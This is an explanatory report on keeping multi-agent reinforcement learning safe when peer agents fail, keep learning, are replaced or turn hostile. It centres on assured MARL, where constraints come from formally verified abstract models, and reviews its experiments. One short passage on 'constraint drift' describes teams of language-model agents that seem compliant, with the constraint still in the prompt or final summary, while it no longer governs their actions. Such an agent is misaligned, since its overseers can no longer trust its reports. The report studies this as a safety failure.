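# Keeping multi-agent reinforcement learning safe when other agents change their behaviour

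## Safety requirements, guarantees and changing peers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment. Researchers apply it to warehouse robots, drone swarms, driverless cars, traffic lights and power grids. Mistakes in these settings can damage equipment or injure people, so researchers put a good deal of work into making the agents meet a stated safety requirement, such as a limit on collisions.

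The outcome of an agent's action depends on what the other agents are doing. A team that kept to its collision limit in testing may therefore break it later just because one machine in the building has started to behave differently. A *peer* is any other agent whose actions affect whether a given agent or team stays safe. Peers can break down, keep learning or turn hostile, and operators can replace them. *Assured Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Robust Agent-Interaction Adaptability* (Riley, Calinescu, Paterson, Kudenko and Banks, 2022) addresses this problem. It extends their earlier method, assured multi-agent reinforcement learning (AMARL), in which a plan verified on a simplified model limits the actions agents can choose from as they learn.

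### Agents, policies and the Markov game

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

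With several agents the standard model is the *Markov game*, which Shapley introduced in 1953 and which also goes by the name of stochastic game. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, write it as a tuple

$$(N,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; \{R_i\})$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $S$ the set of states, $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$, and $R_i$ that agent's reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$, and it takes everybody's action as input. The agents choose at the same moment, so none of them can wait to see what the others do. Their policies taken together make up the *joint policy*.

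Averaging over the peers' choices gives the world as agent $i$ meets it:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The subscript $-i$ stands for every agent except $i$. The right-hand side depends on both the physical world $T$ and the peers' policies $\pi_{-i}$, so $T_i$ changes when a peer changes its policy, even if $T$ stays the same. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to a peer that always plays rock, but not once the peer learns to play something else, even though the rules haven't changed.

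When several agents learn at once, each one's updates can change the best strategy for the others, which researchers call the moving-target problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this as the feature that distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning, where the learner can settle on one fixed best strategy. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) describes the joint game as unchanging, while the peers' updates present each agent with a sequence of different single-agent problems. Riley's doctoral thesis on AMARL, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), notes that, as a result, agents that learn independently and treat their peers as part of the environment have no formal proof of reaching an optimal set of policies, although they often do well in practice.

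Most of that literature is about whether learning converges. For safety, changing peers are also a problem for agents that have finished learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change when its peers update their policies, even if its own policy and the environment stay fixed. The same holds for expected harm if a cost replaces the reward.

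### Three kinds of safety requirement

Researchers usually model safety with a cost function $c$ alongside the reward. It assigns a number to each combination of state and joint action, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call a Markov game with such costs a constrained Markov game. Because the cost depends on the joint action, a peer's action can push an agent over its own cost limit.

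The requirement that algorithms most often handle is a limit $d$ on expected discounted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action at step $t$. The limit applies to an average over runs, so runs below it can offset runs above it. This makes such a limit more suitable for wear or energy use than for injuries.

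A limit on the probability of a bad event leaves severity aside and counts only whether the event happens at all. With $U$ for the set of unsafe states, $H$ for the length of a run and $\delta$ for the accepted risk:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \le \delta$$

Safety requirements are meant to prevent events such as a crash during spacecraft docking or the fall of a legged robot, two examples that Kushwaha and colleagues give. Riley writes such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language that lets software check them against a model. For example, `P<0.1 [ F Errors > 5 ]` means that the probability of ever having more than five errors must be below 0.1.

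Finally there are rules that must hold on every run:

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{at every step } t \text{ of every run}$$

where $h$ is positive exactly in the forbidden states. Torque limits on a robot arm and voltage limits on a power grid usually take this form, because one excess can do permanent damage. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, impose a rule of this type on teams of moving robots: their $h$ is the square of the required separation between two robots minus the square of the actual distance. A rule can also refer to the order of events, as in "always avoid this region unless the door has closed".

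The same behaviour can meet one of these requirements and violate another. Suppose that a robot stays out of a forbidden zone on 95% of its runs and gets stuck there for 40 steps on the other 5%. The probability of entering the zone is 5%, which is within a 10% limit. The expected number of steps in the zone, without discounting, is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is double a limit of 1. The robot also violates a rule against ever entering the zone.

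Discounting can make an unsafe policy meet a limit on expected cost. Suppose failure costs 1 and everything else costs nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision at step 50 adds only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ to the discounted cost, so a robot that is certain to crash at step 50 easily meets a cost limit of 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues describe expected cost in this setting as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, but over long runs the discounted probability can be far lower than the actual one.

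Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, without a discount, the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities, and that sum is the expected count. So a team that keeps its expected number of collisions at or below 0.1 also keeps its probability of any collision at or below 10%. A low probability does not guarantee a low expected count, as the robot stuck in the zone shows. Wachi and colleagues add that requirements which must hold with certainty usually bring more safety and less reward.

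### One robot, ten crossings

A delivery robot has to cross a peer's route ten times per run. Its policy is to drive straight across, so it collides whenever the peer fails to yield. The probability of a collision must be at most 10% per run. In trials, the peer yields with probability 0.99 at each crossing, independently of the other crossings. The probability of a run without a collision is therefore $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so the risk is about 9.6% and the robot meets the requirement.

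Later the peer yields with probability 0.95. Although the robot drives exactly as before, the chance of a clean run falls to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$ and the risk rises to about 40%.

Solving $p^{10} = 0.9$ gives $p \approx 0.9895$, so the requirement fails if the yield probability drops from 0.99 by only about 0.05 percentage points. A rule against any collision at all depends only on which actions the peer might take, not on how often it takes them. It therefore fails as soon as the yield probability drops below 1, even to 0.9999, and fails at both 0.99 and 0.95.

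Whether the peer's failures to yield are independent also matters. Suppose the peer's brakes work on 95% of runs, when it always yields, and fail on the other 5%, when it never yields. Its average yield rate is again 0.95, and it again averages 0.5 failures to yield per run. But the probability of at least one collision is now 5%, which is within the limit. Measuring only the peer's average yield rate is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot is safe.

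### How peers change

In the mildest kind of fault, a peer still mostly follows its trained policy. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) models this as a mixture $\varepsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\varepsilon)\pi$, where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is a disturbed one, either random or chosen to do harm. For a single affected agent, $\varepsilon$ is set at 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is treated as the probability that the peer at the crossing chooses at random between yielding and not yielding, the peer yields with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892, and the risk that it fails to yield at least once in ten crossings is about 68%. A peer can also stop working altogether, which is harmless in its charging bay but not in the middle of the crossing. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective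 Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes malfunction as critical in practice and still underexplored in theory.

When an unfamiliar agent replaces a peer, all of the peer's behaviour changes at once, and the record of the old peer doesn't help predict what the new one will do. The study of such encounters is called *ad hoc teamwork*. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and to a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010, with the aim of building an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) still lists new types of teammate and teammates who are themselves learning as open problems.

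Continued learning, by contrast, tends to be gradual. According to *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, the variation an agent faces scales with its peers' learning rate when their updates are smooth and bounded. But small updates can add up to a violation. If each one lowers the crossing peer's yield probability by 0.0001, the fifth breaks the 10% limit.

A deliberate attack differs from a random fault in its timing. Most errors from a random fault happen when they do no damage, whereas a hostile peer can behave perfectly at nine crossings and then drive into the robot at the tenth.

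Finally, the number of agents can change even if each one behaves as before. Two peers on separate routes, each with ten crossings and a yield probability of 0.99, give twenty chances of a collision and a total risk of about 18%. Because $T$ takes exactly $N$ actions as input, adding an agent also creates a new game, and a proof for the old game may not apply to it. The most common way to train cooperative teams is to give the agents shared information during training and have them act separately afterwards. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such methods typically assume a fixed set of agents. Some designs avoid this assumption. In a method by Guo and colleagues, each robot attends only to its nearest neighbours. They trained it with three robots and three obstacles, and it achieved nearly perfect safety rates with up to 21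 robots or obstacles.

Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, quadrotors, traffic control and voltage control, and found that protection against one of these changes does not carry over to the others. For example, policies that withstood noise in the actions of all agents could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

A change in the physical environment differs from a change in a peer's policy. A wet floor alters $T$ itself, and everyone's braking distance grows although no policy has changed. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish a changed environment from changed teammates or opponents. An agent that records only its own actions and their results cannot tell the two apart, since both appear as a change in $T_i$. Engineers have to correct their model of the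 environment after the floor gets wet, but only their assumption about the peer after a peer changes. Worn brakes on a peer fall between the two cases, because the peer issues the same commands but they have a different effect. The analysis can treat them as either kind of change, as long as it covers them.

### Guarantees and the peers they cover

A safety guarantee, written out in full, is a claim of this form: for every peer behaviour in a set $B$, requirement $R$ holds. For a limit on expected cost it reads

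$$\max_{\pi_{-i} \in B}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le d$$

The set $B$ is the *peer assumption*. A policy that is safe against $B$ is also safe against any subset of $B$, but the converse need not hold. Widening $B$ therefore never adds safe policies and may remove some. The agent may then have to work more slowly, or no acceptable policy may remain.

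In the narrowest case, $B$ contains only the peers the agent trained with. A collision rate measured by testing a team that trained together is evidence only for this kind of guarantee. The guarantee is no wider if the joint policy is an equilibrium, the usual solution concept for a Markov game. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines an equilibrium as a joint policy from which no rational agent has an incentive to deviate alone, assuming that all the others keep their strategies fixed. This does not protect the other agents if a peer deviates anyway, perhaps because a sensor has failed.

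A guarantee can instead cover all peers that keep a stated promise, whoever built them and however they learned. Contracts between agents work this way. The promise can also be tacit, which makes it easy to overlook. Guo and colleagues add a braking margin of $d_0 + v^2/(2a)$ to their required separation, where $v$ is the closing speed, $a$ the available deceleration and $d_0$ a constant. For two robots they set $a$ to twice the maximum deceleration of one robot, which is correct if both brake. If two robots close at 4 metres per second and each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the margin is $d_0$ plus 2 metres. If the peer does not brake, the robot needs 4 metres to stop the approach, so they collide unless $d_0$ makes up the difference. For fixed obstacles, the method already assumes that only one robot brakes. Making the same assumption for peers would remove the need for the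 promise, but the robots would have to keep further apart.

A guarantee can also cover every peer in a bounded set, often an *uncertainty set* around the expected behaviour. For the crossing robot, this could be the set of all peers that yield independently with probability at least 0.99. Readers need to check whether such a result concerns the worst member of the set or the average member. Li and colleagues, for example, define the robustness of a policy as its expected return over a distribution of disturbances. This is a sensible measure, but a policy can score well on it and still fail badly against one disturbance in the set, so it does not support a claim about every member.

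The widest guarantee covers every behaviour the peer is physically capable of. No change in the peer's behaviour can void it, but extra peers can, unless $B$ covers them too. The crossing robot's present policy cannot provide this guarantee, because the peer might never yield. The robot would have to wait until the peer is too far away to reach the crossing in time, and a peer that loiters nearby could keep it waiting for ever. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can provide the guarantee if it treats every peer action as possible, but a loitering peer could still keep the robot waiting for ever.

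### What else has to be true

A guarantee can fail even when the peers behave exactly as assumed, because it also rests on other premises, such as an accurate model. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that shields give hard safety in theory but often need a model of the dynamics, a safe set defined in advance or an outside supervisor. Guo and colleagues' method guarantees the separation rule at every step under what they call mild assumptions, but the safety rate measured in their experiments is slightly below perfect. If the proof is right, at least one assumption did not hold each time the rule was violated.

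Something must also enforce the constraints when the agents act. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for the way enforcement can fade in teams of agents built on large language models. Each agent may seem compliant, and the constraint may still appear in the prompt or the final summary, but it no longer governs the action that matters. A filter between a policy and a robot's motors is presumably less prone to drift than an instruction in a prompt, though someone can still switch the filter off.

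The safety requirement itself must be well chosen. A 10% limit on collisions counts a scrape the same as a fatal crash, and it doesn't count a peer swerving off a loading dock to avoid the robot. According to Riley, safety constraints should be tight enough to keep the agents from harm but loose enough to let them finish the job.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they start. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms meant to be safe throughout training from those meant to be safe only after learning has converged. If peers never stop learning, convergence may never happen, so the second kind of guarantee may never take effect.

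### Robust and adaptive

A *robust* policy meets the requirement for every behaviour in $B$ without changing. An *adaptive* system alters its constraints or its policy after a change becomes observable. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Hu and colleagues use "adaptability" to include policies that cope with unfamiliar partners without further learning, which this report calls robustness. Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from *resilience*, the ability to recover after a disturbance has ended, which they measure by starting a fixed policy from a disturbed state. Resilience is useful, but it does not ensure safety, because a robot can collide with something and then resume its route.

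Adaptation takes time, and until it is complete neither the old guarantee nor a new one holds. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva treat detecting a change and responding to it as separate steps, and their results give a rough idea of how long detection alone can take. Their detector watches the returns of a two-agent team for sudden shifts. They tested it by changing the task, not the peers, with only three training runs per test. After the rewarded target changed, the detector took about 250 episodes on average to raise an alarm, and it had raised about 11 false alarms before the change. A more sensitive variant took about 104 episodes but raised nearly 300 false alarms beforehand. The same statistical test applied to the raw returns missed the change in two of three runs. If the crossing robot's monitor took 250 runs to detect that the peer now yields with probability 0.95, about 100 of those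 runs would contain a collision.

This kind of alarm does not show whether the floor or the peer has changed. It can also fail to go off when the peer's new behaviour endangers people without lowering the return.

An adaptive system therefore needs a robust fallback to use while it re-estimates a peer's behaviour. At the first sign that the peer has changed, the crossing robot might switch to the cautious policy that waits for an empty route, then return to driving straight across once it has a fresh estimate of how often the peer yields. This can work well against slow drift, because the monitor has time to gather evidence while the risk is still small. It helps much less against a hostile peer, which can yield reliably while the monitor collects its estimate and then stop.

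## Constraints taken from a verified abstract model

While an agent that learns alone has to accept how its peers behave, an organisation that runs the whole team can plan for all the agents at once and let each learn only within the plan. Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning (AMARL) takes this second approach. Engineers write a small model of the task, and a model checker, a program that calculates what can happen in the model, finds plans that meet the safety requirement.

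The method began with single agents. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) described an uncertain environment with a high-level model, used a model checker to find policies that met their constraints, and restricted the agent's exploration to one of those policies. In their *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications* (2017), an engineer and an expert on the task supply the model and choose one of the policies that the model checker returns. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, extended the method to teams, where, unlike with a single agent, a choice in the model does not necessarily belong to the agent that will carry it out.

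### Building the model

The example is a nuclear power plant with six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, and two patrol robots. The robots must visit each room at least three times without running out of battery. The battery rule counts as a safety requirement because a person would have to go in and fetch a stranded robot. Room 4 is highly radioactive, and radiation damages robots too, so they should spend little time there.

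The engineers first decide which facts bear on these requirements. They keep the rooms, the routes between them, the battery power each route uses and the risk of passing through room 4. They leave out the robots' exact positions and paths. From room 3, a robot has only six possible moves, including two to room 1 and two to room 4 by different hallways. Where a detail is left out, Riley and colleagues use a pessimistic value, so they base the battery power a move uses on the worst-case distance between the two rooms.

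The result is an *abstract Markov decision process* (AMDP). A Markov decision process is the version of a Markov game with a single decision-maker. An abstract one merges many detailed states into one and many small movements into one action. Riley gives its transition probabilities in the thesis as

$$\bar T(\bar s, \bar a, \bar s') = \sum_{s \in \bar s} w_s \sum_{s' \in \bar s'} T(s, \bar a, s')$$

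Here $\bar s$ is a group of detailed states, such as all the positions in room 3, and $\bar a$ is a high-level action, such as "go to room 4 by hallway A". The weight $w_s$ reflects how often the detailed state $s$ occurs within its group, so the abstract probabilities depend on the robots' behaviour. If robots start to gather at the far end of a room, the average changes even though the building is the same. Worst-case values, such as those for battery use, avoid this dependence and make the plan more cautious.

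The next state may depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include how often the robots have visited each room. Riley and colleagues record each room as never visited, visited once, visited twice, or visited three or more times. Two robots in six rooms have 6 × 6 = 36 possible arrangements, and six counters with four values each have $4^6$ = 4,096 combinations. The counters therefore raise the maximum number of states from 36 to 147,456. A third robot would multiply this maximum by six, and a seventh room by more than four.

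The engineers write the model in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker. One of the printed commands reads:

```
[visit0_1_1] !done & r1=0 & visits1<N ->
    1:(r1'=1) & (visits1'=visits1+1);
```

The label in square brackets names a move from room 0 to room 1 by robot 1. The conditions for the move are listed before the arrow: the mission is unfinished, robot 1 is in room 0, and room 1 has had fewer than `N` visits. The effect, given after the arrow, is that with probability 1 robot 1 is in room 1 and the room's visit count increases by one.

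A visit by either robot raises the room's count. When the count reaches `N`, neither robot can enter that room again in the model. Each command moves only one robot, and a single planner decides which robot moves next and where it goes, which makes the AMDP simpler than a Markov game. A danger that arises when two robots meet, such as a collision, would need its own cost in the model.

### Stating the requirements

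AMARL states requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the language of the earlier formula about errors. A PCTL formula starts from labels that are true or false in each state, such as "finished", and can combine them with "and" and "not". `P` limits a probability, `F` means "at some point", `X` means "in the next state", and `U` means that one condition holds until another does, optionally within a set number of steps. An extension adds `R`, which limits the expected total of a cost or reward collected along the way.

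For the plant, Riley and colleagues use three formulas:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robots complete all visits with probability at least 0.80 | `P>=0.80 [ F finished ]` |
| The battery level does not drop below 0.35 | `R>=0.35 [ F finished ]` |
| The risk of damage does not exceed 0.20 | `R<=0.20 [ F finished ]` |

The battery requirement concerns the charge that remains, but the printed part of the model adds up the charge the robots spend, such as 3 units for going from room 0 to room 1 and 1.5 for going to room 2. The limit makes sense only after one is converted into the other. Every printed move succeeds with probability 1. If that is true of the whole model, a fixed plan completes the mission either always or never, so a completion threshold of 0.80 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.

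The risk in room 4 depends on which hallways a robot uses to enter and leave. A robot that uses hallway A both ways is inside for about 30 seconds, at a risk of 0.03. Using hallway A one way and hallway D the other takes 34 seconds, at a risk of 0.04. Using hallway D both ways takes 46 seconds, at a risk of 0.07. The model sums these risks over both robots. As with expected collisions, the sum is never lower than the probability of at least one damaging event. For example, three visits by the safest route have a total risk of 0.09, and if the visits are independent, the probability of damage is $1 - 0.97^3 \approx 0.087$.

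With exactly three visits, every choice of doors meets the 0.20 limit except using hallway D to enter and leave on all three, which gives 0.21. Whether the team stays within its limit depends mainly on the number of visits.

### Finding a plan and learning within it

The model checker now searches the model exhaustively. For a cost such as risk, the basic calculation finds, for each state $s$, the lowest expected total $x(s)$ that the robots can still achieve on the way to finishing:

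$$x(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar T(s, a, s')\, x(s') \Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the move and $A(s)$ is the set of moves available in that state, including the moves of both robots. In finished states, $x$ is 0. Recording the best move in each state gives a plan.

Low risk and low battery use can conflict, so there may be no single best plan. PRISM can return a set of *Pareto-optimal* plans, meaning plans that no other plan beats on one objective without losing on the other. For example, one plan might save battery by taking a shorter route through the radiation, while another goes around it. The expert then chooses among them. For the plant, *Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Quantitative Verification* (Riley, 2021) reports that PRISM produced a single plan that met all the requirements.

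A plan is a list of moves, each with a starting room, a destination and a robot. In Riley and colleagues' example extract, robot 2 goes from room 2 to room 0, and robot 1 then shuttles between rooms 3 and 1. The engineers turn the plan into constraints by removing any action that conflicts with the plan from each robot's options. In the plant, this left each robot with two rooms of its own and two shared rooms. The robots still have plenty to learn, because the plan does not cover details the model left out.

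To preserve the verified total risk, the constraints must also stop the robots from repeating a risky move more often than the plan does. If a robot may enter room 4 by hallway A any number of times, seven visits at 0.03 each bring the risk to 0.21, although every visit uses an approved route.

### Experiments with two and three robots

Riley and colleagues trained the plant robots in a simulator for 200 episodes with the constraints and for 200 without. Each robot learned separately by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every action in every state. A robot received a larger reward for reaching a room that had gone longer without a visit, and an extra reward for moves that used little battery.

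Without constraints, the robots took more than 150 episodes to learn to complete the patrol consistently. Robot 1 often ran out of battery, and the robots exceeded the permitted exposure, especially in episodes when they failed to finish and kept driving around. Their final policy completed the patrol at the lowest possible risk, which the paper gives as 9 (matching three visits at 3% each), but it broke the battery limit. The constrained robots learned to complete the patrol sooner, quickly began keeping enough battery in reserve, and never exceeded the risk limit, though they did not reduce the risk to its minimum.

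In these experiments, "risk" is the sum of the numbers assigned to the routes the robots took. The result is good evidence that the constraints kept the robots to acceptable routes, but it can't confirm that 30 seconds of radiation really carries a 3% risk of damage, because the simulator and the model both use that figure.

Riley measured risk the same way in the thesis, with five training runs per experiment. The first map, Map A, has eight patrol points, two of them radioactive, and a risk limit of 10%. Without constraints, two robots learned over 300 episodes to save battery, but they repeatedly broke the risk limit, even late in training, although the reward function penalised damage. With constraints, the risk stayed at about 7% in all 300 episodes. The constrained robots had less battery left than the unconstrained ones until about episode 200, and more after that.

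The PRISM model printed for this map adds 0.1 to the risk for each entry to a radioactive point and 0.1 for each exit. Six required visits therefore add at least 1.2, so these numbers cannot be probabilities on the same scale as the 10% limit. Anyone who reuses the model has to establish the scale first, because the verified total cannot be interpreted without it.

Riley tried three learning algorithms under the constraints on Map B, with six patrol points and a risk limit of 20%. Independent Q-learners ignore each other's choices. Team-Q learners estimate the value of joint actions. WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast, policy hill climbing", adjusts the probabilities of actions faster when the agent is doing badly. The table gives the results at the end of training, including the total charge left in the two robots.

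| Algorithm | Battery left | Risk | Last episode with an empty battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 11% | 100 |

The three teams behaved differently, but none exceeded 20% at any point in training. This supports the claim that AMARL's risk limit does not depend on how the agents learn or how far their training has progressed. However, both robots in a team always used the same algorithm, so Riley did not test a team whose robots learn differently from each other.

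Map C has eleven patrol points, three of them radioactive, and a mixed team of three robots. Two are light and use little battery but have weak shielding. The third is heavy and well shielded. The model accounts for these differences by using separate values for each type of robot making the same move. Under PRISM's plan, the light robots took the long trips and the heavy one stayed close to the radioactive points. After 20 episodes, robots no longer ran out of battery. The risk was mostly between 8% and 15% and settled at about 11%, below the 20% limit.

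The last task uses deep learning, with neural networks in place of the Q-table. Three identical robots enter a building with a flag in each of its nine rooms. They must collect at least six flags while keeping the cumulative risk of detection by surveillance cameras below 30%. Cameras cover seven hallways, and the probability of detection is 5%, 10% or 15% each time a robot passes through one of these hallways. Riley modelled each room as one state and each hallway as one move. In the verified plan, the robots collect seven flags. One robot goes through a 10% hallway, another goes through a 10% and a 5% hallway, and the third avoids the cameras.

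The robots then trained for 1,400 episodes of up to 6,000 steps, each using only five laser sensors to detect its surroundings. They used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. At first they had trouble leaving the starting rooms, partly because they got in each other's way. In all five runs they eventually learned to collect the seven flags. The risk varied a good deal between episodes but never passed 30%.

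### A peer outside the plan

In all these experiments, every robot in the building was under the plan. Suppose that the plant robots have a plan with three visits to room 4, all in and out by hallway A, for a total risk of 0.09. The operator then replaces robot 2 with a machine from another supplier, and nobody applies the constraints to it. The newcomer does everything the plan asked of robot 2, but it also makes two extra visits to room 4, in and out by hallway D. The total is now

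$$3 \times 0.03 + 2 \times 0.07 = 0.23$$

which is above the limit of 0.20. If the visits are independent, the probability of damage is $1 - 0.97^3 \times 0.93^2 \approx 0.211$, so the team fails on that measure too. Robot 1 has behaved exactly as before.

PRISM's calculation was correct, but its assumption that the plan controls every agent failed. The equation for $x(s)$ takes the minimum over both robots' moves, so it gives the risk when both cooperate. For a peer that chooses freely, the calculation would have to use the peer's worst move, as model checkers for games can do.

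The model may not contain the situation that caused the failure. In one of Riley's listings, `N` is 3, so neither robot can visit any room more than three times. This cap just keeps the model small when the plan controls the whole team, but it becomes an unenforced assumption about a peer's behaviour when the plan doesn't control that peer.

The plan tolerates some misbehaviour because it leaves 0.11 of the permitted risk unused. One stray visit by the worst route raises the risk to 0.16, and three by the safest route raise it to 0.18, both within the limit. If the expert had chosen a plan with three visits at 0.04 each, one stray visit by the worst route would raise the risk to 0.19, and a second would take it over the limit, to 0.26. A low-risk plan therefore gives some protection against peers, but probably uses more battery. The margin is smaller in the camera task. If the robots pass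 only the camera hallways named in the plan, the risk is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25, and one more pass through a 10% hallway raises it to 0.35. AMARL does not calculate these margins, but an engineer can easily do so from the model.

The peer assumption here is the set $B$ of all joint policies in which every agent takes only permitted actions and no action costs more than the model allows. Peers that keep learning stay in $B$ as long as their constraints remain in force. This is an advantage over a guarantee that covers only the policies the team had when testing ended.

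Whether a breakdown stays inside $B$ depends on where it happens. If robot 2 stops in a harmless corridor, the radiation risk does not rise, but the mission fails because nobody visits robot 2's two rooms, which robot 1 is not permitted to enter. If robot 2 stops in room 4, its exposure no longer ends after 30 seconds, so the figure of 0.03 is wrong.

A replacement can also leave $B$ while following the plan exactly. If a light robot replaces the heavy one on Map C, it will visit the same radioactive points with less shielding. Its permitted actions are the same, but their costs are higher than those PRISM used. A hostile peer can ignore the constraints, and an additional robot does not appear in the model.

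### Generating the abstract model automatically

Riley and colleagues warn that even if every agent obeys the constraints, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the abstract model. In their method, experts write this model by hand. The thesis adds a program that generates the PRISM code from a table with a row and a column for each room. Each entry records whether the move between two rooms is possible, along with its reward and cost. This saves work, but the experts still have to fill in the table correctly.

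El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), at Imperial College London, addressed this problem in the same year in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*. They also call their method assured multi-agent reinforcement learning and also build on the work of Mason and colleagues. They use an algorithm to generate an abstract Markov game from the full one, and prove which requirements carry over.

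Their algorithm first groups all states that have the same labels, for instance the same flags collected and the same robots caught. It then looks for a group in which one state offers a joint move that another state cannot match. Matching means reaching the same other groups with the same probabilities, possibly by a longer sequence of moves. The algorithm splits any group that contains a mismatch and continues until none remain.

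The abstract and the full game are then related by *stutter bisimulation*, which means that each can reproduce the other's behaviour if one ignores steps that change no label. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that two such games satisfy exactly the same formulas in a fragment of PCTL without the "next" operator and without step limits. The fragment excludes these because one abstract move can stand for many real steps. A limit on the probability that a camera ever catches robot 1 therefore carries over to the full game, but a limit on the probability that it does so within ten steps may not.

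They tested the method on Mason and colleagues' flag-collecting task, with three robots instead of one and cameras watching some of the doorways. The extra robots increase the number of states from about 15,000 to about 820 million. The probability of being caught must be below 0.15 for robot 1 and below 0.30 for each of the other two, and all three must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.80. For the safety requirements, the abstract game assumes that the robots pass every camera in full view.

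El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 arbitrary joint plans instead of using the model checker to find a best plan. They checked each plan with Storm, another model checker, and one met all the requirements. Under this plan, the probability that a camera catches robot 2 is 0.297, barely within the limit.

During training, a shield blocked any action that did not fit the plan, left the robot where it was and gave it a penalty. The robots always kept to the plan with the shield, but in a comparison without it, they left the plan in 61% of episodes. The trained robots also did better than the abstract game predicted, as cameras caught robot 2 with a probability of only about 0.12. Presumably the robots learned to pass the cameras under better cover, which the pessimistic model does not allow for.

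El Mqirmi and colleagues' proof carries the model's safety guarantees over to the environment, but it does not cover peers outside the plan. The verified plan is a joint plan, and the method is limited to fully cooperative agents. They also switch the shield off after training, arguing that the robots have learned which actions to avoid. Without the shield, nothing keeps a robot within the plan if it goes on learning or develops a fault. Riley's constraints, by contrast, stay in place after learning.

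One of their results shows that compliance can be harder to learn when a teammate drops out. The trained team collected slightly less reward than Storm had calculated, 7.70 against 7.80. The verified model included the loss of a teammate, but El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the reward may have been lower because cameras caught a robot too rarely for the others to learn their part of the plan for that case.

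### The limits of the method

Riley considers the need for prior knowledge AMARL's main limitation. The experts must know the hazards, and at least roughly how likely they are, before learning starts, so the method suits a mapped building better than a disaster site. Reinforcement learning is attractive largely because it can do without such knowledge. The algorithm of El Mqirmi and colleagues also needs this knowledge, since its input is the labelled Markov game itself.

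Model size is another obstacle. Riley used at most three agents and did not determine how many the method could handle. On Map C, three robots, eleven patrol points and a four-valued counter for each point allow up to $11^3 \times 4^{11}$, or about 5.6 billion, combinations. The robots cannot reach all of them, and model checkers can store large models compactly, but a fourth robot would still multiply the number by eleven. All of Riley's tasks also involve navigation, where rooms and hallways suggest an obvious abstraction, but a power grid or a market has no equally obvious one.

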